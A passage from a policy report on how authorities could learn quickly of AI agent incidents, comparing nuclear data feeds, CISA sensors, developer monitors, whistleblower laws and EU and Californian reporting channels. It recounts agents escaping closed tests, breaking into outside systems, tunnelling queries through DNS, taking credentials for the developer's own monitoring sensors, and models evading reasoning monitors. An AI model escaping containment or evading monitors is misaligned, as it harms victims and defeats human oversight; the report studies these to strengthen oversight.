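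The NRC's solution was the Emergency Response Data System (ERDS), which sends readings directly from a plant's computers to the NRC's operations centre. It covers four subjects:

- the reactor core and its coolant, including pressure, temperature and water level, to judge whether the fuel is likely to be damaged;
- the containment building, including its pressure and hydrogen concentration, to judge whether it might fail;
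- the release of radioactivity;
- the weather, to predict where a release would drift.

Each reactor has its own feed, which must send new values every 15 to 60 seconds. Each value has a quality label, such as "validated", "questionable" or "bad", and a reference library lists what the reading means at that plant. Operators normally test the link every quarter. The NRC's regional offices can also see the data, as can nearby states on request.

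The operator has to switch the feed on as soon as possible after declaring an "alert" or anything more serious, and no later than one hour afterward. An alert is the second-lowest of four emergency classes. Until the operator declares one, the NRC receives no live data through ERDS.

The NRC's *Emergency Response Data System* (1989) described ERDS to plant owners as a voluntary programme, but the NRC later made it compulsory. In 2007 the agency replaced the original mainframe computers and moved the data onto internet connections. The operator still activates the feed. In July 2026 the NRC proposed more flexible emergency planning for all types of reactor, so some of the detailed rules may change.

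The feed therefore depends on the operator's decision, but the NRC leaves operators much less discretion than AI laws leave developers. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Appendix E to Part 50*, requires operators to be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first indication that conditions have crossed a threshold. They may not use those minutes as a "grace period" to fix the plant and avoid a declaration. The thresholds are based partly on instrument readings. The operator agrees on them in advance with state and local governments, and the NRC approves them.

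ERDS helps officials follow an emergency they already know about. If an operator used all the time allowed, the data would start 75 minutes after the first indication. But the operator must be able to notify state and local governments within 15 minutes of the declaration, so they could hear of the emergency 45 minutes before the feed starts.

A feed that also switched on only when someone declared an emergency would have done little in the AI cases of 2026. OpenAI recognised its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, nine days after the agents entered, and documented the Medicare breach about 54 days after it happened. The feed would have stayed off during those delays unless someone had declared an emergency sooner.

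The nuclear thresholds would be more useful to copy than the switch. An AI law could define an emergency as any connection from a closed test to an address outside an approved list, and give the developer 15 minutes to declare it. Around 26 May, OpenAI's staff saw agents breaking the rules by reaching the internet. Under that rule, an authority would have learned of this about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

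A continuous feed can still miss a danger that its instruments don't measure. For example, ERDS would probably not have revealed the corrosion at Davis-Besse, because none of its readings shows the thickness of a reactor's lid.

### CyberSentry

Through its CyberSentry programme, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can detect threats at companies that run critical infrastructure without waiting for the companies to report them. CISA installs its own hardware and software at these companies to monitor their office networks and industrial control systems (CISA, 2023). If its analysts find a threat in the data, they notify the company and help to resolve it. CISA can send more support if the company asks.

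Companies join voluntarily under an agreement with CISA and pay nothing for the service or the equipment. Each gets a dashboard for its own security staff. In return, CISA can search for signs of an attack that are too sensitive to share widely, and can connect attacks on different companies.

CyberSentry's coverage is narrow. In June 2023, CISA was seeking only a "select number" of additional partners, MeriTalk reported. The Biden administration requested $48.2 million for the programme in its 2024 budget, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Pursuing Partnership, Launches Webpage for CyberSentry Program*. That is nearly five times the annual budget of the US government's AI testing centre.

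There is little evidence of results. CISA says that CyberSentry has "added significant value" for itself and its partners, but CISA runs the programme and was recruiting new partners when it said so. An independent assessment would need to count the intrusions that CISA's analysts found before the companies did, and the false alarms the analysts raised.

CyberSentry monitors the networks of possible victims, so it could help them notice AI agents. An authority could also put similar equipment at an AI developer, on the connection between its research network and the internet, to detect agents going out as well as hackers coming in. Encryption would hide most of what the agents sent, but not which addresses they contacted. The authority would see any alert itself, even if the developer's staff overlooked or dismissed it.

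Monitoring both ends of an intrusion would help most with attribution. Hugging Face's investigators found the name of an OpenAI server among the traces their intruder left, but for several days they did not know what it meant. Analysts with sensors at both companies might have linked the intrusion to OpenAI much sooner.

### What developers' own monitors catch

Developers already have many of the alerts that a feed would need. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a new system that checks an agent's work in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

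The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams immediately. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

The company also built a central system for stopping runs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes how the system connects to every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system fails. An authority could receive an automatic message whenever anyone used the system.

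On 20 September, OpenAI's monitors caught an agent that had found a way out of a closed training environment and was sending questions to an outside chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours. If the alert was in the most serious category, staff took far longer than the August rule allowed.

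That incident is a good argument for a feed. An authority that received the automatic alert would have known about the incident within 15 minutes, more than two hours before OpenAI stopped the agent. The 35-second shutdown would have saved little of that time, because somebody has to decide to use it first.

Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI mainly monitored its internal use of frontier models and its largest training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. By November it was monitoring all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A feed set up in the spring could have shown no alerts while agents in unmonitored runs broke into other people's systems.

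Monitors can also miss incidents in the runs they cover. If a model deliberately did poor work without contacting any outside system, it might never trigger an alert, and an authority relying on the feed would see nothing unusual.

Some models may also be able to hide an escape. In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning. Most of the evidence came from tests in which the model was instructed to evade the monitors. Astra was also less likely overall than an earlier model to break security restrictions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring as one of three methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, because each has weaknesses.

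An authority could measure some of these gaps by running simulated escapes, without telling the monitoring staff when, and counting how many produce an alert. The tests would also show whether the feed still works.

### Ten thousand false alarms for each escape

Suppose a developer carries out 10 million agent runs a day and one in 100 million is an escape. The developer's monitor detects 90% of escapes and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless runs.

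On average there is one escape every ten days. The monitor raises 1,000 false alarms a day, or 10,000 for each escape. If the authority received them all and spent five minutes on each, it would need ten or eleven people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Only about one alert in 11,000 would be real, rather than one in 10,000, because the monitor misses some escapes.

Even a monitor that caught every escape would still raise 10,000 false alarms for each one. Escapes are so rare that a tiny error rate on harmless runs produces far more alerts than the escapes do.

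Requiring a second, independent signal helps much more. For instance, the network's records might show an agent connecting to an address outside an approved list. Suppose this check also catches 90% of escapes and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs, ten times the monitor's false-alarm rate.

| When the authority gets an alert | Chance of catching an escape | False alarms per escape |
|---|---|---|
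| The monitor flags the run | 90% | 10,000 |
| The monitor and the network check both flag it | 81% | 10 |
| Either of them flags it | 99% | About 110,000 |

A duty officer can investigate ten false alarms in ten days, but the authority misses 19% of escapes instead of 10%. The developer could keep the alerts that came from only one signal so that investigators could search them if a victim later complained.

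The improvement depends on the two signals producing false alarms for different reasons. An authorised security test may set off both, because it can resemble an attack and connect to unusual addresses. If a tenth of the monitor's false alarms also set off the network check, the combined rule would produce 1,000 false alarms per escape instead of ten. A complaint from a victim or a warning from a compute provider would be a more independent second signal than another of the developer's tools.

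Real alert rates may be lower than in this example. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reported that an earlier OpenAI system had analysed tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions, or roughly seven a day, led to moderate alerts that needed human review, and many of those came from deliberate tests. A small team could read that many. No alerts reached the highest severity level, so a feed limited to that level would have been empty.

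### Privacy, secrets and pooled data

A feed of raw records from public chatbots would give the government the private conversations of a very large number of people. The authority can avoid most of this by limiting the feed to training and testing, where both the Medicare and Hugging Face agents were running. Models that a company's own staff use are harder to cover because their records could include confidential company material. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI's can reach its source code and employees' Slack messages. Automatic alerts about contact with outside systems would contain much less of this material than full records.

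Trade secrets raise a similar problem. An agent's full record may show how a company trains its models, and even the number of runs could help a rival estimate the size of a project. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a record of a security failure can also be valuable to "a plaintiff, regulator, or prosecutor". Companies might respond by recording less, though they would find it harder to weaken an alert that software writes and sends than a report that a lawyer reviews.

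A pooled store of raw records from five developers would contain working passwords, unrepaired software flaws and details of how each company's monitors work. Spies would want it, and so might an agent trying to avoid detection. During the July breach, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring tool. It would be safer to leave the raw records with each developer and send only alerts and the codes from the tamper-resistant log to the authority.

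NRC rules require isolation devices wherever ERDS could communicate with a plant's safety systems. An AI feed should likewise carry data only from the developer to the authority, so that someone who broke into the authority's computers could not send commands to the developer's. It should also accept messages only in a fixed format, so that an agent could not use it to send information out.

### A fast feed that developers could quietly weaken

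An automatic feed could be the fastest way for a government to learn of an incident, provided a duty officer is there to receive it. It removes the notification delay and most of the intake delay, and when a monitor works, the detection delay can be minutes. Nobody in government knew of the Medicare incident for weeks. If OpenAI's present monitors had been running on 19 June and had flagged the agent, a US authority receiving the feed could have known that day, though it would still have had to warn Australia.

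The feed's reliability is harder to judge. It would probably have included the security alert of 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. But OpenAI's on-call staff saw that alert and let the test continue, and an official who knew the system less well might have agreed with them. The authority would also need later alerts from the same run to connect the June alert to the server failure a week later.

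A developer that knows every alert will reach the government also has a reason to make its monitors less sensitive. A rule like one in ERDS would help. Plants must tell the NRC about changes that affect the readings within 30 days after making them, and must give at least 30 days' notice before making any other change that could affect transmission. An AI developer could be required to notify the authority before changing what triggers an alert, and then to repeat the simulated escapes. Sensors run by the authority would be more independent, but they would cost more and reveal less about what an agent was trying to do.

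Developers would probably accept a limited feed more readily than a permanent official with the right to enter their offices. In September 2026, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", though a company can support regulation in general and still oppose a live connection to the government. Requiring good monitoring would be expensive for developers that do not already have it, but sending copies of a few serious alerts would add little cost for those that do.

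ERDS moved from a voluntary programme to a legal duty in about two years, and an AI feed might start the same way. A few developers could send containment alerts from their research runs and simulate escapes to test the link. A legislature could then decide whether to require the feed from all developers. The authority would need a duty officer from the first day of the pilot, because alerts sent at the weekend would otherwise go unread until Monday.

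## Reports from employees

An employee can report that nobody is monitoring certain runs, which a data feed would not show. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that slowing the tests down would delay the models' release. Twenty House Democrats described this exchange in a 29 October letter to Sam Altman, citing The New York Times (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). There is no sign that the warning reached a government.

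Employees may also know about an event before the company has decided how to classify it. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. If a team member had told an authority the next day, it would have had 45 days' warning before the agents entered Hugging Face. The employee would only have had to describe the event, not determine whether it was a critical safety incident.

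Few employees will report an incident to the government if they might lose their job for it or don't know whom to contact. Laws on whistleblowing (reporting an employer's wrongdoing or dangerous conduct) mostly deal with what happens to employees after they report.

### Who can report under SB 53

California's general labour law already protected any employee who reported lawbreaking to a government agency. Since January 2026, SB 53 has also protected reports of certain dangers that break no law. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, this added protection applies only to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A broad reading of that definition would include almost anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic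 risks. The on-call staff who handled OpenAI's security alert on 27 June could not have known which reading a court would choose.

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The belief can turn out to be wrong, but the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. The institute points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, and it worries that a threshold so high and so hard to calculate will deter employees from reporting.

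Covered employees can take such a warning to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The list leaves out journalists, outside evaluators, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. The law also does not expressly protect a public warning, even when the danger is imminent.

Any employee, covered or not, can report a violation of SB 53, such as a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to report a critical safety incident. But a developer that hasn't reported an incident is not in violation until its 15 days are up, so an employee who relies on this protection may have to wait for the company to miss its deadline.

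An OpenAI employee who read the write-up of the Medicare breach in August would have had trouble using either protection. Nobody could plausibly have expected a break-in at a statistics portal to cause 50 deaths, and the breach probably did not meet the definition of a critical safety incident. The general labour law might have helped more, because the employee would need only reasonable cause to believe that a law had been broken. Entering an outside server without permission may violate the main US anti-hacking law, although it is unsettled whether a company breaks that law when its agent acts without instructions. Reporting to the Australian government would have been riskier than reporting to the FBI, because California's law protects reports to "a government or law enforcement agency" without specifying whether a foreign one counts.

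### The anonymous channel and the people left out

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must send the employee a monthly update on its response and brief its board every quarter. That schedule could work well for a complaint about weak monitoring, which may take weeks to fix, but it is much too slow for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which lasted two and a half days.

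Employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who reports an honest hunch may therefore have no claim under the law if the company identifies and punishes them. The institute notes that the law does not expressly stop a company from trying to identify the sender. Identifying the sender may not be difficult when only five people have seen an alert.

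Contractors have no protection under SB 53 or the general labour law, although developers often hire them to attack models in tests and evaluate their safety. A contractor who works full-time for one developer over a long period might persuade a court that they are an employee. The law also doesn't cover evaluation firms or their staff, so Irregular's engineers could not have relied on it to report the Gemini break-ins.

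The state's labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit is a bigger threat than the retaliation fine because the employee can seek damages and a court order. Once the employee has shown that the report contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

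### Protection in Europe and the unfinished federal bill

The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language, without giving their names. The tool encrypts reports and lets the office ask anonymous reporters further questions.

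The EU's whistleblower directive began protecting employees who report breaches of the AI Act on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the agents entered Hugging Face. Before then, it protected them only if what they reported also breached another EU law it covered, such as the rules on data protection or product safety.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, extra protection | Covered employees | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Since January 2026 |
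| California's general labour law | All employees | Violations of law, including SB 53 | Yes |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Yes |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | Breaches of the AI Act | Since 2 August 2026 for the AI Act |
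| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees; a version from June 2026 adds contractors | AI-related violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security | No |

The directive also protects relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation over the report. In California, spouses often both work in AI and have no such protection. Under the directive, people can also go public if they have reasonable grounds to think that the danger is imminent. But European courts and authorities enforce it, so an engineer in San Francisco could use the AI Office's tool and still have no practical protection from being fired. The directive also allows slow responses, giving national authorities up to seven days to acknowledge a report and normally three months to tell the sender what they have done about it.

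Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the bill the strongest proposal so far, mainly because employees could report a serious danger without identifying a broken law. The paper gives the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body. It is unclear whether any current law would protect that person. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

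The bill has not become law. In June 2026 it was still before the Senate's health and labour committee, where only one of the 23 members had co-sponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. There is no sign that the amendment has been adopted. The sponsors will have to reintroduce anything that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

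### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) writes that they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI first said the three researchers it fired had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October it called their conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected leaks of model designs to an outside expert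 over Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The company already had reason to worry about its secrets, because an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met had been arrested before the firings.

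The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the breach. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

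Both accounts could be partly right, since someone can contact an outsider for good safety reasons and still break a rule about how to do it. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the three mishandled. It might be unable to do so without revealing the information, but its account is hard to check without those details.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers warned that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Whoever is right about the firings, an engineer who cannot tell which conversation led to them may avoid any similar-looking conversation, including lawful ones with a government. There is no public measure of this effect, but OpenAI's board could look for it in the quarterly briefings that SB 53 requires, which should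 show whether staff have raised fewer concerns since October.

SB 53 would probably do little to settle the dispute, because it does not protect employees' reports to METR or Redwood Research. An employee who tells an evaluator about an incident takes a risk they would avoid by telling the Attorney General, even if the evaluator is much better able to understand the incident.

Earlier disputes at OpenAI were about contracts. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. Anonymous OpenAI employees also complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that year, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Senators asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether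 staff agreements were keeping people from reporting risks to regulators.

### Tips in other industries

There are no public figures on how fast or accurate tips from AI companies' staff are, and no known case of an employee telling a government about a control incident before the company did. Older programmes give some idea of what to expect.

Fraud examiners have long found that tips uncover more workplace fraud than any other method. In its 2024 survey, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners attributed 43% of cases to tips, more than half of them from employees. But the typical fraud had lasted a year before anyone discovered it. An AI incident may be easier to recognise, because an escaped agent often sets off an alert, while a fraudster tries to look normal.

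Pilots, mechanics and controllers in the United States can report aviation safety problems confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. If they report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation, unless it involved an accident or a crime. Similar protections for employees of AI companies could lead to earlier reports, because the first person to know of an incident may be the one who left a test connected to the internet or let a suspicious run continue.

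The SEC's experience suggests that a government offering rewards may have to sort through many tips to find the useful ones. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. In the 2024 fiscal year it received almost 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people. Excluding the tips from those two, that is about one award for every 230 tips. The share of useful tips is higher, because awards often concern tips from earlier years and many good tips lead to smaller penalties or none. Internal hotlines get a higher share of useful reports. NAVEX, a company that sells hotline software, found that its typical client confirmed at least part of about 45% of the reports it investigated in 2023.

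Estimates of retaliation vary widely. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had brought 17% of them to light, compared with 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. These were public scandals, where companies had the most reason to retaliate. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a research group supported by companies, surveyed American workers more broadly. Among those who had reported misconduct, the share who said they had suffered retaliation rose from about a fifth in 2013 to 79% in 2020. Such a large jump suggests that the results depend a lot on who responds and what they count as retaliation.

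Even a low rate of retaliation could deter employees at a frontier developer from reporting incidents, because they have few comparable employers to move to and many hold shares worth more than their salaries.

### A line for emergencies

Whistleblower law offers employees a remedy if their employer punishes them, but someone who has just watched an AI agent enter a hospital's network also needs to reach a person who can warn the hospital. An emergency line for such reports would help an official stop the agent. California's Attorney General already runs a hotline for whistleblowers, but it refers calls to other agencies for review and possible investigation.

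The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety line is a better model. Anyone who works at a nuclear plant can call it, and outside office hours the call goes to the agency's operations centre. An AI version would need a duty officer at all hours too, with contacts at every developer and at foreign cybersecurity agencies.

The caller also needs a safe way to make contact. A company can see what its staff do on their work laptops, and OpenAI reportedly looked at personal phones too. The line should accept calls and encrypted messages from private devices, and keep the caller's name from the company. Even so, if the duty officer asked a developer about a particular server an hour after an alert, the company could guess who had called. Officials could make guessing harder by sending every developer questions about its outside connections at random times, so that a question would not prove there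 had been a tip.

The duty officer must also know that the caller is who they claim to be. A message like the false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police could lead officials to investigate an incident that never happened. Employees could register with the authority in advance and receive a code to quote when they call. An unregistered caller could still report an incident, but the officer would look for a second source before issuing a public warning.

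Permission to share confidential evidence is the hardest part to arrange. Since 2016, US law has protected people from liability under trade secret laws if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not cover a near miss that breaks no law, or stop an employer from firing the person who reported. An AI law could permit staff to tell the duty officer about any agent that enters an outside system or gets out of a closed test, whether or not the event is illegal or meets the definition of an incident. The permission should extend to contractors.

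Callers could report an incident without copying many secrets. An incident ticket number and the time of an alert would be enough for the authority to order the company to preserve the right records and then ask for them. This would also protect employees from accusations of taking model designs.

The line should not get too many calls. If 1,000 people at each of five developers could see such alerts, and one in 50 called each year, the line would get 100 calls a year, or about two a week. A cash reward like the SEC's would bring in more calls, many of them from people with nothing useful to report. The same officer could answer calls from victims and compute providers.

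### Comparing a legal remedy with a phone call

In the Medicare case, an employee who rang a duty officer on the day OpenAI documented the breach could have got the warning to Australia by 13 August, which was day 55, instead of day 92. Legal protection alone would not guarantee an earlier warning, because a careful employee would first see a lawyer and gather evidence, which could easily take as long as the 29 days that OpenAI took. Neither the phone call nor legal protection would have shortened the 54 days before the company noticed the breach.

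The Hugging Face case shows more clearly what a reporting line could add, because staff saw so much beforehand. It also shows that the line's main weakness is that employees share their company's idea of what is normal. An agent that cheats on a test may look like an ordinary nuisance to people who see it every week. The on-call staff who let the test continue after the alert of 27 June would not have called, however safe it was to do so. A specific trigger for reporting, such as any contact between a closed test and the open internet, would help.

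Employees who call a reporting line should raise fewer false alarms than victims or outside researchers, because they can check the logs first. Some will still have a grudge or mistake an authorised test for an incident. Employees depend on the developer for their pay, but unlike invited evaluators, they do not need its approval to know what is going on. They are more likely to report what they know if they have strong legal protection, and the line would work badly without it.

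Protecting whistleblowers has unusually broad political support. In August 2026, Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI ensure no employee suffers for protected whistleblowing, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. House Democrats asked for a similar promise in October. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records that 22 groups backed Grassley's bill. This support has not yet produced a federal law. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

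A government could open an emergency line without waiting for Congress, because naming a duty officer and publishing a phone number requires no new powers over companies. Developers could waive their confidentiality rules for calls to that number. To address concerns that staff might use the line to pass on trade secrets or pursue grudges, they could limit the waiver to the few facts a duty officer needs, which would expose much less than the access companies already give outside evaluators.

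## How California, the EU and Washington handle incoming reports

California, the European Union and the US federal government have each opened channels for reports of AI incidents. None has announced a round-the-clock desk to receive them. Only the EU can legally demand a frontier developer's records before the developer confirms an incident.

| | California | European Union | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
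| Who may report | Developers and any member of the public | Developers, their staff, companies that build on their models, and others with a complaint | Developers, voluntarily |
| Who reads the report | The Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office | Three federal agencies; a White House task force is planning its own process |
| Round-the-clock desk for AI incidents | None announced | None announced | None announced, though one of the agencies takes cybersecurity reports at all hours |
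| What it may do before the developer confirms the event | Pass the report on and ask the developer questions | Demand documents and evaluate the model | Warn possible victims and ask the developer questions |

### California's public portal

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept incident reports from the public as well as from developers. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a secure portal where both can file confidentially. Hugging Face could have used it in July without knowing whose agents had broken in. The researcher who later found traces of the May probing could have used it too.

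State officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to Pho. OpenAI therefore did not have to report it to California, but anyone else still could. However, the office has to review only developers' reports. This makes some sense, because a form open to 39 million Californians will attract many minor complaints, but it also means the office would not have to review a warning from a company under attack.

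The office has little authority to act on a warning. It can forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and officials are free to phone the developer. But SB 53 does not let the office demand logs or halt a test, and Brookings notes that the state's Attorney General handles penalties. Companies may speak more freely to an office that cannot fine them, though their lawyers will know that it can share what they say.

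According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the reporting mechanism is meant to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner". The Office of Emergency Services is well placed to do this because it already runs a warning centre that takes calls about chemical spills and other disasters at any hour. If the AI portal sent urgent reports there, the state would not need to hire a new duty officer, although the existing one would need a short script and the phone numbers of people at each developer.

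Outsiders will find it hard to judge how well the office performs. CalMatters (2025) reported that incident reports are closed to public records requests and may be redacted even for legislators. The office will send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised, combined information, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. If the annual report included the typical time between an incident report's arrival and its first reading, it would expose an intake delay like the one in Australia without revealing any company's secrets.

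### Sorting urgent reports from the rest

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice. The report lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers, Michael Chen, now works at the office, which seems to be hiring people who have thought about this.

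The legal category of an incident is a poor guide to its urgency. An official who sorted reports by whether they met SB 53's definition would have put the Hugging Face breach at the bottom. Officials would judge urgency better by asking whether the agent may still be running, whether it has entered somebody else's system, and whether the victim knows about the incident.

Judged by those questions, a report from Hugging Face on 13 July would have been urgent because the agents were still running somewhere, even though the company had already removed the intruder. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal described an event 83 days old, but it deserved a phone call the same morning because the flaw was still open and the victim did not know. The false murder tip in Philadelphia could have waited for office hours once somebody had warned the police. The reporting portal could put these questions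 at the top of its form and send worrying answers to a person immediately.

California may yet widen the duty to report. In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill by SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, after eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against it. The politics have shifted since then, but an amendment could expand safeguards without lowering the threshold for reporting.

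### What Brussels knew and when

The EU's AI Office learned early of OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face breach. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before making them public, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI recognised its agents on 20 July and announced its role on 21 July, so the notification delay was about a day, compared with 29 days in the Medicare case. The total delay, counted from the agents' entry into Hugging Face, was nine or ten days.

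The office could not yet force either company to say more, because its enforcement powers did not begin until 2 August. It sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI's announcement, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions.

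The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, has not named the companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that she described requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring how models are used. The security questions include whether developers run their models in environments they cannot break out of.

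### Powers that do not depend on the developer

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out three powers, each stronger than the last.

- Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can require a developer to provide technical documents and other information. A developer that ignores the request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, risks a fine.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model and its source code. It can do this when the documents are not enough, or when the Act's panel of scientific advisers warns of a serious risk.
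- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

These powers don't depend on the developer reporting an incident or agreeing that one occurred. If they had been in force when Hugging Face made its disclosure on 16 July, the office could have asked every major developer that day whether the agents were its own. The Act seems to allow this, though it would have been an unusual use of a power meant for checking paperwork.

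The powers are less suited to stopping an attack. The Act encourages the office to discuss a problem with the developer before ordering changes, and the developer can avoid an order by offering binding commitments. Withdrawal from the market is also a poor remedy for a model that was never on the market, such as the one that broke into the Medicare portal.

The office has sources besides developers. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, the whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. These companies might notice odd behaviour before the model's developer does.

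The European Commission's AI Office has few people to read incoming reports. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that it has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. That is probably enough specialists to staff a night and weekend rota, but the same people also have to supervise developers' routine compliance. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

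### Was the breach reportable in Europe?

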